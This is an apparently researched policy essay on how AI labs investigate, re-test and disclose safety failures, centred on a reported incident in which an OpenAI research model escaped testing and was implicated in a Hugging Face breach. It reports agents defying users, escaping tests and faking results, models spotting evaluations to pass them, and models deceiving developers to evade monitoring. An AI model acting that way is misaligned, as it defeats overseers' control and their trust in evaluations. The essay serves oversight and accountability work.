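METR has called for broader access than this. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the organisation documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users, escaped tests or faked results. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review the investigations of the worst ones, with the ability to run the models involved and study their training data.

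### What OpenAI changed, and who can check it

OpenAI announced many corrective actions, the most drastic of which concerned the research model. The company deactivated and encrypted the model and quarantined its weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run. By July 25, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. It also delayed training runs for newer models. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks and that its largest planned runs remained on hold.

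Most of these measures are sensible, but outsiders can confirm very few of them.

| What OpenAI said it did | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|
| Quarantined the research model's weights | Hardly. The outside investigators could not query the model, but they had only OpenAI's word that its own researchers could not either. |
| Delayed training runs | Not directly. A late product launch is visible, but it could have other causes. |
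| Isolated risky tests more strictly and cut their access to networks | No, unless OpenAI lets someone inspect or attack its test systems. |
| Extended the monitoring of models' written reasoning to more training and testing | Only from inside, by examining the alerts and what staff did about them. |
| Began training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible | Partly. Anyone can give a released model an impossible task. |
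| Began writing clearer rules on who must respond and who can stop or restart a run | Only if OpenAI publishes the rules and a record of how staff apply them. |
| Reported the flaws in Artifactory to JFrog, the company that makes it | Yes. JFrog can confirm this, and OpenAI gave a public reference number for one flaw. |
| Notified Hugging Face | Yes. Hugging Face can confirm it and has published its own timeline. |

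The actions that would have prevented the incident are all inside OpenAI, while those that are easy to verify mostly involve another company. A nuclear regulator would have its own inspectors check that the internal actions worked.

One new rule addresses what went wrong on June 27, when the test continued because nobody was sure that it had to stop. When the monitoring system sends one of its most severe alerts, responders are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is an improvement because it makes stopping the default when responders are unsure, but it will help only if the monitoring system rates the alert as severe.

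OpenAI says that its Safety Advisory Group and a safety committee of the board have reviewed the investigation and the plans, but both belong to the organisation under review. CrowdStrike, a security firm, checked key findings, but OpenAI had retained it to assist the company's lawyers. This arrangement can make it easier to keep an expert's work confidential. The lawyers had good reason to be careful, since Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Alabama's attorney general had already subpoenaed the company. The more honestly OpenAI explains its staff's mistakes, the more it helps anyone who sues it. US aviation law eases this conflict by keeping the NTSB's reports out of lawsuits for damages, but OpenAI has no such protection.

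### Assessors inside the labs

After the incident, several organisations argued that outsiders should be inside a lab before anything goes wrong. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outside testers had usually seen only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier in development. The argument is convincing up to a point, because an assessor on the premises in late May might have heard about the message board and asked why the training was still running.

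The METR team that Anthropic let in that October has six members. They have desks and company equipment at Anthropic and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require them to redact sensitive information, and it has said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

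OpenAI followed in November with a pilot involving four organisations. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models in training, testing and internal use try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception, as described in its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The other two organisations are METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

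OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them, but agreed that the company had not kept the pledge.

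The table compares both arrangements with an official air accident investigation.

| | Air accident investigators | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who lets them in** | The law | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| **Access** | Unrestricted access to the evidence | Similar to an employee's | Limited to an agreed scope |
| **Veto over the report** | None | None | None, as the assessors publish independently |
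| **Redaction** | The authority decides, within the law | Anthropic can require it | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
| **Publication** | Within 12 months if possible, with yearly statements if not | METR publishes its results | The assessors publish, but OpenAI can ask for a delay |

Giving up the veto is a big step, especially since Anthropic had one over METR's earlier review of its Risk Report. But redactions can still remove much of what a reader needs. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators said they could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers advance faster. That is a legitimate worry about research secrets, but the redactions mean the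 public must take METR's word for much of the argument.

METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Apollo has secured a similar right to explain the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI. Any outside reviewer should insist on such a right, because without it readers cannot tell whether a report has been heavily edited.

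These assessors also do a different job from accident investigators. They mostly study models, tests and safeguards over a set period, and a lab that disliked their conclusions could decline to invite them back. Being on site would help them investigate a failure because they would already know the systems and the people. But they would still need a mandate to ask why staff made a particular decision, and the Hugging Face review had no such mandate.

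It makes sense for a lab to start its own inquiry immediately, because it may need to stop something within hours and nobody else knows the systems as well. If the failure is severe, an outsider should then take over investigating why it happened, and should choose the dates and the questions. The lab should agree in advance on what counts as severe. Under a rule that an outside inquiry begins whenever a model gets out of its test environment, the one at OpenAI would have begun in May.

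Labs will object that an outsider with this much freedom could expose security flaws or trade secrets. In aviation, the NTSB normally keeps trade secrets confidential, but it can publish them when this is necessary to protect health and safety. The board makes that decision, generally after giving the company a chance to comment. A lab could copy this without a new law by letting a third party that both sides trust rule on disputed redactions.

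## Running the safety tests again after launch

Re-testing means properly running the missing or faulty safety tests after the release decision. An investigation can explain why staff skipped or rushed a test, but finding out whether the model is dangerous requires running the test properly. Labs don't always do this, and Anthropic did not say that it had rerun the weak tests it admitted to in 2024.

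### How much a bad test matters

A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how a faulty test can affect a release decision. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of having a dangerous ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Suppose also that a safe model always passes the test.

Now imagine 1,000 such models, of which 100 are dangerous. A full test that catches 90% of the dangerous ones stops 90 and lets 10 through, along with all 900 safe models. Of the 910 models that pass, 10 are dangerous, or 1.1%. This is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. If *p* is the chance of danger before the test and *s* is the share of dangerous models that the test catches, then the chance that a model is dangerous even though it passed is:

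*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)]

The table applies the formula to worse tests, and to a re-test.

| Testing | Dangerous models that pass, out of 100 | Safe models that pass, out of 900 | Chance that a model that passed is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full test, catches 90% | 10 | 900 | 1.1% |
| Rushed test, catches 50% | 50 | 900 | 5.3% |
| Invalid test, catches none | 100 | 900 | 10% |
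| Rushed test, then an independent full re-test | 5 | 900 | 0.6% |
| Rushed test, then a full re-test with the same blind spots | 10 | 900 | 1.1% |

In the first three cases, the lab can truthfully announce that its model passed. But a pass on the rushed test leaves almost five times as much risk as a pass on the full test, and a pass on the invalid test gives no information.

The re-test does very well in the fourth row because the two tests are independent, so a dangerous model that passed the first is no more likely than any other dangerous model to pass the second. The full re-test therefore catches 45 of the 50 dangerous models that the rushed test missed. Assuming independence is optimistic in practice. If the rushed test was just a shorter version of the full one, any dangerous model that can pass the full test has probably passed the short one already. The ten hardest cases then get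 through both, and the lab ends up at 1.1%, the same as if it had tested properly the first time. If the lab repeats the rushed test with the same questions and methods, it may stay at 5.3%.

Tests share blind spots when they use the same questions, the same ways of prompting the model or the same assumptions about what an attacker would try. So a re-test needs to be different from the original as well as longer.

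Even a good re-test will usually find nothing. Of the 950 models that passed the rushed test, only 45, or just under 5%, would fail the independent re-test. The purpose of re-testing is to catch those models, so a pass doesn't mean the exercise was a waste of time.

### Setting up a re-test

The lab must first decide which version of the model to test. Providers often update models that run on their own computers, so the version people are using after three months may not be the one the lab released. The lab should test the current version first, because that helps to establish whether users and the public are at risk now. It should also keep a copy of the original, because nobody can later settle whether the release decision was sound without testing it. The test settings matter too, because a model can often do more with extra computing time or better tools.

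The lab should use the pass mark that applied at launch, because a lab that already knows roughly how its model will score can usually think of a reason why a different mark would be fairer. For example, a week after xAI set its 50% limit for lying on the MASK test, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. Gallagher, who writes about how the watchdog Midas Project tracks labs' safety policies, reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that dishonesty is arguably more dangerous in a model that acts for its user.

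The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that leading companies' frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds. If a lab has no numerical pass mark to restore, it should write one down before anyone runs the re-test. A lab also needs a new mark if the original test was invalid, because the same score on a different test may indicate a very different level of danger.

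The tests should preferably be run by someone other than the team that wanted the launch. An outside tester has no decision to defend, but one whom the lab picks and pays may still be lenient. American audit regulators recently debated the same problem. In September 2026, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress set up to oversee the auditors of public companies, dropped a plan to make the larger audit firms bring in an outsider to assess how they judged their own quality control. As Ho reports in *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism*, its chairman argued that the reviewer might prefer to preserve the relationship with the firm, since the firm would choose, pay and evaluate the reviewer and could remove them. Members of the board's investor advisory group wanted to keep the requirement. George Botic, a PCAOB member who voted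 for the overall package, doubted that cost was a serious problem for the five largest firms.

The chairman's worry is reasonable, but it is a reason to make the reviewer more independent, not to go without one. For example, a lab could agree on the fee in advance and give up the right to dismiss its tester before the results are in.

Homewood and colleagues consider having accounting firms, specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, or both check whether a lab follows its framework. Using both would suit a re-test well, because the evaluators know how to test models and the accountants could confirm that they tested the right version against the right standard. Outsiders bring a security risk. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found third parties caused 247 security incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020. But a tester mostly needs to use the model, and doesn't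 need a copy of its files.

A re-test also needs a deadline, because people are using the model in the meantime and staff will move on to the next model if no date is set. OpenAI's single week for GPT-4o was too short, so a few weeks may be reasonable. Missing the deadline should count as failing the test, because otherwise the easiest way to avoid a bad result is to delay.

Finally, the lab should commit in advance to what it will do if the model fails, as OpenAI's team did with its fallback plan for GPT-4o. The decision is harder after a launch, because customers depend on the model and the lab can dispute a failed result. Tests do give false alarms. If the re-test in the example wrongly flagged 5% of safe models, it would flag 45 safe models along with the 45 dangerous ones. A lab could then truthfully say that its failed model was as likely to be safe as not, but that would still leave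 a 50% chance of severe danger. The lab should therefore plan to restrict the model first and argue about the result afterwards.

### The auditor's rule

An auditor examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on them, which investors then rely on. Since 1983, auditors have had a written rule for what to do if they later discover that the work behind an opinion was incomplete.

The version of the PCAOB's *AS 2901* that applies until December 15, 2026 covers cases where an auditor left out a necessary procedure but nothing suggests that the accounts are wrong. A lab that skipped a test on a model that has caused no trouble is in a very similar position. The auditor must consider whether the opinion can stand without the missing work, since other checks may make up for it. If it can't, and people are still relying on the report, the auditor should promptly carry out the procedure or a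 satisfactory alternative. If neither is possible, the auditor should consult a lawyer.

The revised AS 2901, which takes effect on December 15, replaces that rather weak ending. An auditor who lacked enough evidence for an opinion should either obtain it or act to prevent future reliance on the report. Auditors will also find it harder to argue that nobody is relying on an old report, because its inclusion in the company's latest required filing normally counts as evidence that people are.

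The PCAOB's *AS 2905* sets out how an auditor should prevent people from relying on a client's accounts. The auditor advises the client to tell the people using them. If the client refuses, the auditor warns each of the client's directors, and then normally notifies the regulators and any users it knows of. If the investigation will take a long time, the client should tell people not to rely on the accounts until it is finished.

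The revised AS 2901 was due to take effect in December 2025, but the PCAOB postponed it by a year without changing the text (Federal Register, 2025). In September 2026 the PCAOB (2026) loosened QC 1000, the broader quality control standard that starts on the same day, but did not list AS 2901 among the changes. Bramwell (2026) reported in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'* that the Securities and Exchange Commission approved those changes on November 2, and Prickett (2026) confirmed in *QC 1000 amendments approved a month before new accounting quality regulation* that the December date had not changed.

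A lab could do the same, and either run the missing test properly or stop telling people that the model passed. Under QC 1000, an audit firm that finds a fault that could leave an opinion without enough evidence must also consider whether its other audits have the same fault. A lab that discovers an invalid test should likewise check which of its other models passed it.

The comparison is limited because an auditor is separate from the client and can report directly to a regulator, whereas a lab is testing its own product. Having a rule also hasn't made auditors reliably careful. The PCAOB (2024) reported that auditors had failed to get enough evidence for their opinions in about 40% of the public company audits it reviewed in 2022, up 11 percentage points from 2020. Inspectors tend to choose riskier audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower, but the finding suggests that somebody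 has to look for missing work before any rule about repairing it can help.

### Daihatsu's crash tests

Japanese carmakers have to show that each model meets government safety standards before selling it, and they run many of the tests themselves. In April 2023, after a whistleblower came forward, Toyota's subsidiary Daihatsu admitted that it had rigged side-collision tests. That December, an independent committee reported 174 more irregularities, affecting 64 models, some of them no longer in production. In some crash tests, engineers had set off the airbags with a timer instead of the car's sensors.

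Daihatsu halted shipments of all its models in Japan and abroad. The transport ministry inspected the company, and government testers retested the models against the safety standards. Over the next few months the ministry cleared most of them, in batches. It revoked its approval of three closely related small trucks, sold by Daihatsu, Toyota and Mazda, because it considered the misconduct involving them especially serious. Daihatsu also recalled about 320,000 cars over a possible problem with their door locks in a side collision.

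Most of the cars turned out to be fine, as one would expect if Daihatsu generally built safe cars and cheated to save time. But buyers could not have known this from falsified results, and the recall suggests that checking again was worthwhile. The government had advantages that nobody re-testing an AI model has at present. It set the standards, could keep new cars off the market until it was satisfied, and could crash another car of the same model, knowing that the car would behave the same way in a test as on the road.

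### Google's Deep Think release

Google's release of an updated Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026 is a more ambiguous case because it was unclear which model the company had tested, and when. Deep Think is a mode in which a Gemini model uses more computing power on difficult problems. When Google announced the original version in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, it said safety testers would get access before subscribers.

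The Deep Think update came out on February 12 and scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. As Gallagher points out, Google's framework committed the company to new evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". When asked whether Google had published any, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had run additional evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

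On February 19, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Google said the new model's "upgraded core intelligence" had first appeared in Deep Think the week before. If so, Google's first answer had relied on tests of the wrong model, and subscribers had been using an unannounced model for a week.

The results were fairly reassuring when they came. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a full evaluation focused on Deep Think mode. In four of the five risk areas, the model stayed below Google's alert thresholds, which are meant to give warning before a model reaches a dangerous level. It crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, as Gemini 3 Pro had, but stayed below the dangerous level in further tests. Allowing for the extra computing it used, Deep Think did considerably worse on the cyber tests than the ordinary mode.

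The model card does not give the dates of these tests. Google may have finished them all before February 12 and published the results late, or it may have run some of them afterwards. Google has not admitted a process failure, and there may have been no testing failure. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had earlier made Gemini 2.5 Pro available without a model card, although a spokesperson said Google had tested it before release. A lab could prevent most of this confusion by attaching a date and an exact model version to every result.

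Google has since changed the rule. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) requires a new full assessment of a later version of a model if that version is materially more capable and Google believes the added capability could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. This is sensible for routine updates, since a model can get better at poetry without becoming more dangerous. It would be a bad rule for deciding whether to re-test after a process failure, because the failure puts the original reasons for accepting the risk in doubt.

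### Are late tests worse or better?

People who run a safety test after launch have more reason to want a pass than those who run it before. Karnofsky described pressure at Anthropic to avoid a slowdown, though according to Gallagher, he does not believe that it led to unreasonable judgments. Failing a model already on sale also means telling customers that the lab was wrong, which may create legal risk. These pressures can affect the result even if nobody falsifies anything, because testers make many small choices, such as how many attempts to allow and whether a borderline answer counts. An outside tester and a fixed pass mark would remove much of the problem.

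Repeat tests would do less about models that recognise when they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues warn that models can now also exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. Google DeepMind tests situational awareness, which is how well a model can work out facts about its own circumstances. It found that Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost 100% of the time on three challenges that no other model had solved consistently, including one about how often the model was under oversight. The model was inconsistent on other challenges, so it stayed below the alert threshold.

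A model that can recognise tests will not necessarily use that ability to deceive anyone. But if a model behaved well whenever it detected a test, it would pass the original test and the re-test for the same reason, and the second pass would provide almost no new evidence that the model was safe. This is the worst kind of flaw for the two tests to share, because even a new team with plenty of time could miss it.

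After launch, a lab can examine records of what the model did for actual customers and build new tests from those tasks. These tests should be harder to tell apart from ordinary work. Google DeepMind says that it tries to learn from monitoring its models after release. The lab would have to protect its users' privacy, and if the model has changed since launch, old records may be a poor guide to the current version.

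A few months without a visible incident are only weak evidence that a model is safe, however. Suppose, again for illustration, that a dangerous model has a 5% chance of causing a visible incident in its first three months. For a model that passed the rushed test, three months without one would lower the chance that it is dangerous only from 5.3% to 5.0%. Severe misuse is rare, and people planning it have reason to hide it. Real use gives much better evidence about common faults, such as flattery or carelessness with files, because they appear often enough to count.

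Testing after launch also gives testers more time, since they no longer have a launch date to meet. By then, researchers and users may have found better ways to draw out what the model can do, so a careful late test could catch a danger that even a full test at launch would have missed. The late test may be harder than the original one, but that matters only for deciding whether to blame the lab, because people using the model need to know what it can do now.

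A test run after launch by outsiders, with fresh tasks and enough time, is probably better evidence than the rushed test it replaces. If the launch team simply runs its old tests again, a pass is much weaker evidence, though a fail would be very credible because everyone involved had hoped for a pass.

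## Telling regulators, customers and the public

A careful re-test takes weeks, and people keep using the model in the meantime. Some of them chose it because of a system card that the lab now knows is unsound. A hospital that uses the model to answer patients' questions might want to add its own checks, but it may not know to do so unless the lab tells it something is wrong.

A lab may have three quite different things to disclose:

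- Harm: the model has hurt someone or caused serious damage.
- A near miss: something happened that could have caused serious harm but didn't, as when an agent escapes from its test environment and staff stop it in time.
- Non-reliance: people should stop relying on a safety finding that the lab published, because the work behind it was missing or faulty. The model itself may have done nothing wrong.

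AI law mostly covers incidents that cause harm, along with a few near misses. When a safety process fails but nobody is hurt, the useful disclosure is usually a notice that people should no longer rely on the results of that process. No AI law clearly requires a lab to issue such a notice.

### What labs must report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident", a term with four meanings:

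- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm. The law sets the bar for such a risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

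Only the fourth can occur without anyone suffering harm.

New York adopted the same four meanings in March 2026, when it replaced the text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The reporting rules, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), take effect on January 1, 2027 and require much faster reporting than California's.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most advanced ones, to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). An incident counts as serious only if an AI system's malfunction leads to some harm, such as a death (definition quoted by the law firm DLA Piper, 2025). The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets specific deadlines. It is a voluntary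 code that labs can follow to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, and Meta declined.

| | What a lab must report | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The four kinds of critical safety incident | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same four kinds | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the lab determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so |
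| EU, Article 55 and the Code | Serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure and serious cybersecurity breaches | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Two days for infrastructure, five for cybersecurity, ten for a death and 15 for most other harm |

In both states, a lab that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Under the Code, a lab updates its report at least every four weeks and sends a final report, with a root cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving the incident.

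All these deadlines start when the lab finds out, so a lab that monitors its models badly gets more time. New York's rule is a little better in this respect, because a lab cannot delay the deadline by declining to reach a conclusion.

None of these reports goes to customers. Both states exempt the reports from public-records laws and will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. California's legislators explained the exemption by saying that the reports could contain information that threatens public safety. That is a good reason to withhold the details of a security flaw, but a weaker one for hiding that an incident happened.

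### A rushed test that hurts nobody

Suppose a lab's safety framework calls for four weeks of biological testing, but its staff finish in one. The lab publishes a system card that rates the risk as low. Two months after launch, its managers conclude that the tests were too limited to support the rating, though nobody has been harmed.

In California this is not a critical safety incident, so the lab doesn't have to report it as one. A lab can face a civil penalty for breaking its own framework, but the Act doesn't require it to report the breach. The Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. That exception might protect the original rating, but it would be much harder to invoke if the lab repeated the rating to a customer after learning that the tests were inadequate.

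It is less clear whether leaving the old card on a website counts as making a misleading statement. Until a court decides, a cautious lawyer might prefer silence to a correction that admits a breach. The Act does require large developers to send summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use to the state, normally every three months, with "written updates, as appropriate". A developer could include a correction there, but those summaries are confidential and don't cover risks from public use.

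The state is therefore most likely to hear about the rushed test from an employee. The Act protects staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general that the lab has violated the Act. Large labs must also let these staff report concerns anonymously within the lab, and update them monthly on what it is doing about their report.

New York's incident rules would not cover the rushed test either. An earlier version of the bill, which the New York State Senate published in 2025, had a broader definition of a safety incident, which included the critical failure of "technical or administrative controls". A testing procedure is arguably an administrative control. But the incident also had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, and an unfinished test rarely provides that. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes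 RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the new state office can add reporting or publication requirements by regulation. The office would do well to use that power for non-reliance.

The EU's Code comes closest to covering this case. Before a lab puts a model on the market, it gives the AI Office a Model Report explaining why the risks are acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification "has been materially undermined". The Code's examples include a development suggesting that the risk assessment was materially inaccurate. A rating that depended on a week of inadequate tests would probably qualify.

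Near misses are another reason to update the report. The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. A rushed test doesn't fit this definition well, since a bad test of a harmless model never comes close to causing an incident. The lab would do better to cite the damage to its justification as the reason for the update, because it can do that without knowing whether the model is dangerous.

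Once the lab has grounds for an update, it must repeat its full risk assessment, except for any work that is still sound. This is a good rule because it ties disclosure to re-testing. But the lab only has to finish within "a reasonable amount of time". It then has a firm deadline of five business days to give the AI Office the new report, starting when the lab's managers approve it. The lab could therefore spend months re-testing before telling the regulator about both the problem and the solution. Customers may hear nothing even then, because the lab must publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

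The Code also requires a lab that has reason to think it has materially departed from its framework to assess its compliance, list any departures since the last assessment, and explain them. The lab must send the AI Office its framework and any updates, but the notification rule does not mention the assessment. A regulator that knew about the assessment could ask for it.

### Models that never go on the market

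The EU duties may not apply to a model that a lab uses only internally. The International Association of Privacy Professionals' *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* applies this argument to the Hugging Face intrusion, for which an internal research model was mainly responsible. If the argument is right, OpenAI had no duty under Article 55 to report what that model did.

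Recital 115, in the Act's preamble, gives some support to a wider reading. It calls for a report when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident", and development starts long before a sale. But a recital can only help courts interpret a duty, not create one, and "development" here could also mean further work on a model that is already on the market.

*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) examines two other ways to bring internal models under the Act. One is to treat a lab as placing a model on the market when it builds the model into an AI system for its own use. The other is to read "placing on the market" broadly enough to include making a model available within the provider's business.

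The broad reading strains the Act's wording, since a model that never leaves the company is not on any market in the ordinary sense. The argument from internal systems is stronger. Recital 97 exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, which implies that the Act covers some internal uses. The recital also limits the research exemption to models whose "sole purpose" is research, development and prototyping. That exemption would be hard to apply to a model that staff rely on to run a public service, but it easily covers a research model undergoing a hacking test.

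So the gap probably exists for models like the one in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI might still have had to report GPT-5.6 Sol's part in it, if that model was on sale in Europe by then. The two American laws don't have this gap, because they count incidents whether or not the model has been released, and they require the report to state whether internal use was involved. However, their threshold for harm is high, so they miss less serious incidents.

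### What companies and nuclear plants must announce

American securities law imposes a kind of duty that AI law lacks. Auditors must try to stop people relying on an unsound audit report, and Item 4.02 of Form 8-K places a similar duty on the company whose accounts are wrong. If its board or authorised officers conclude that investors should no longer rely on past accounts because of an error, the company must disclose this publicly within four business days. It must identify the accounts, give the date of the conclusion, briefly describe the facts as far as it knows them, and state whether it has discussed the matter with its auditor.

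The company doesn't need the right figures before it tells investors that its old accounts are unsound. It can publish corrected accounts months later. The EU's Code doesn't separate the warning from the correction in this way.

A non-reliance announcement need not suggest fraud either. In April 2021, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission warned that many blank-cheque companies, which raise money to buy another business, might have misclassified their warrants. Hundreds of these companies restated their accounts, and many announced non-reliance. The error was mostly technical and did not mean that any money was missing.

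The rule's weakness, which labs would quickly find, is that the deadline starts when the company reaches its own conclusion. Managers can delay by continuing to study the question, or decide that an error is small enough to correct quietly in the next accounts. The auditor provides some protection, because a company must also make an announcement if its auditor advises it to stop people from relying on an earlier audit report. Outside evaluators could do the same for AI. If METR told a lab that people should stop relying on one of its evaluations, the lab would have to disclose this even if it disagreed.

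Nuclear regulators require more reporting of near misses. Under 10 CFR 50.72, American reactor operators have long had to telephone the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within one, four or eight hours of certain events, depending on urgency. These include conditions that "could have prevented" a safety system from doing its job, even if nobody needed the system at the time. Under 10 CFR 50.73, the operator must then send a written report within 60 days on the causes, possible consequences and corrective action. The commission makes most of these reports public.

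A rule like this would have required Anthropic to report promptly that it had left its bioweapon filters off on its contractor platforms, because the filters could not have stopped anyone while they were off. California's law would have required a report only if harm on the scale it specifies had followed.

The 60-day rule also exempts a plant operator from filing a report when a routine safety test was only late and the equipment passes. This makes sense for a pump, since a late test can show that it works. A similar exemption would be more dangerous for an AI model, because a re-test may miss the same problems as the original and people outside the company have already relied on the result. A lab should have to disclose the missing test before it knows whether the model will pass.

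Another set of nuclear rules, 10 CFR Part 21, covers suppliers as well as operators. A company that suspects a serious defect in a part has 60 days to evaluate it or send an interim report. Once a responsible officer learns that the defect could create a substantial safety hazard, the company has two days to notify the commission and 30 days to report in writing. A supplier that cannot judge how serious the defect is must tell its customers within five working days so that they can evaluate it. AI labs are often in this position, because they seldom know everything their customers have built on their models.

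This much reporting has drawbacks. In 2018, the nuclear industry's trade association asked the commission to drop the urgent calls for events that were not emergencies, arguing that they were a needless burden. Too many trivial reports can also make the important ones easy to miss. But AI regulators have the opposite problem, since a lab can now have a serious near miss without having to report it to anyone. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents as events that "did or could have caused harm", which would be a better starting point than the American definitions.

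### A non-reliance notice for a system card

For the lab with the rushed biology tests, a notice might read:

> On July 20, we concluded that nobody should rely on the biological-risk rating in our system card for Model X, because we completed only one of the four weeks of testing that our safety framework requires. We have found no evidence that the model is dangerous, but we do not know whether it is below our risk threshold. An outside team will finish the tests by August 31, and until then the model will refuse detailed requests about dangerous pathogens.

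The notice covers only the rating in doubt, so customers can keep using the card's other results, such as those on coding errors. It also avoids the misleading claim that the model is safe because nobody has found a problem. The lab should put the notice at the top of the system card and keep the original text visible below it. It should also send the notice directly to business customers, regulators and anyone it knows has cited the rating, since few people reread a system card.

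Four business days would be a reasonable deadline, as in securities law, because a lab can write such a notice without new test results. The four days should start when the lab has reasonable grounds for doubt, as under New York's rule for incidents, so that managers can't delay the notice by putting off the conclusion.

The notice could draw attackers to a model that may be dangerous. This is a serious concern, but the lab can address it by restricting the model before publishing the notice and not revealing which requests got through. Customers may also ignore notices if they get one for every clerical mistake, so labs should issue one only when the missing or faulty work could have changed a published rating or the decision to release the model. A missed deadline for an otherwise sound test would not qualify.

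### What labs have disclosed so far

Google's late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was a simpler failure, because the company had published no finding for people to rely on. Google released the model in late March 2025 without the card. Nolan and Kahn (2025) pointed out in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that the company had promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish a safety report for each major new model, and had made similar promises to the G7 and at a summit in Seoul. On April 2 a spokesperson told them that the card was "forthcoming", but a week later Google had still not published it. The spokesperson didn't address whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model.

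Google's Tulsee Doshi told TechCrunch that the company considered the launch experimental and would publish a model card when the model became generally available. The card came out in mid-April, about three weeks after the launch. Paying subscribers had been using the model all that time, so the "experimental" label reflected Google's release plans more than the level of risk.

California has since closed most of this gap. A large developer must now publish a summary of its risk assessments no later than the day it makes a new frontier model available to others, unless the primary purpose of that access is to develop or evaluate the model. A lab might claim this exception for an "experimental" launch, but would struggle to justify it if subscribers were using the model for their own work.

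OpenAI has gone beyond what the law requires in reporting near misses. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, describe a scheme the company announced on September 16. Any employee can flag a case of a model misbehaving, and safety and alignment staff then place it on one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish cases that are ready to disclose within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Larger investigations, which generally involve complex cases affecting other organisations, take longer. Staff who want to disclose a case but are overruled can appeal to senior leadership.

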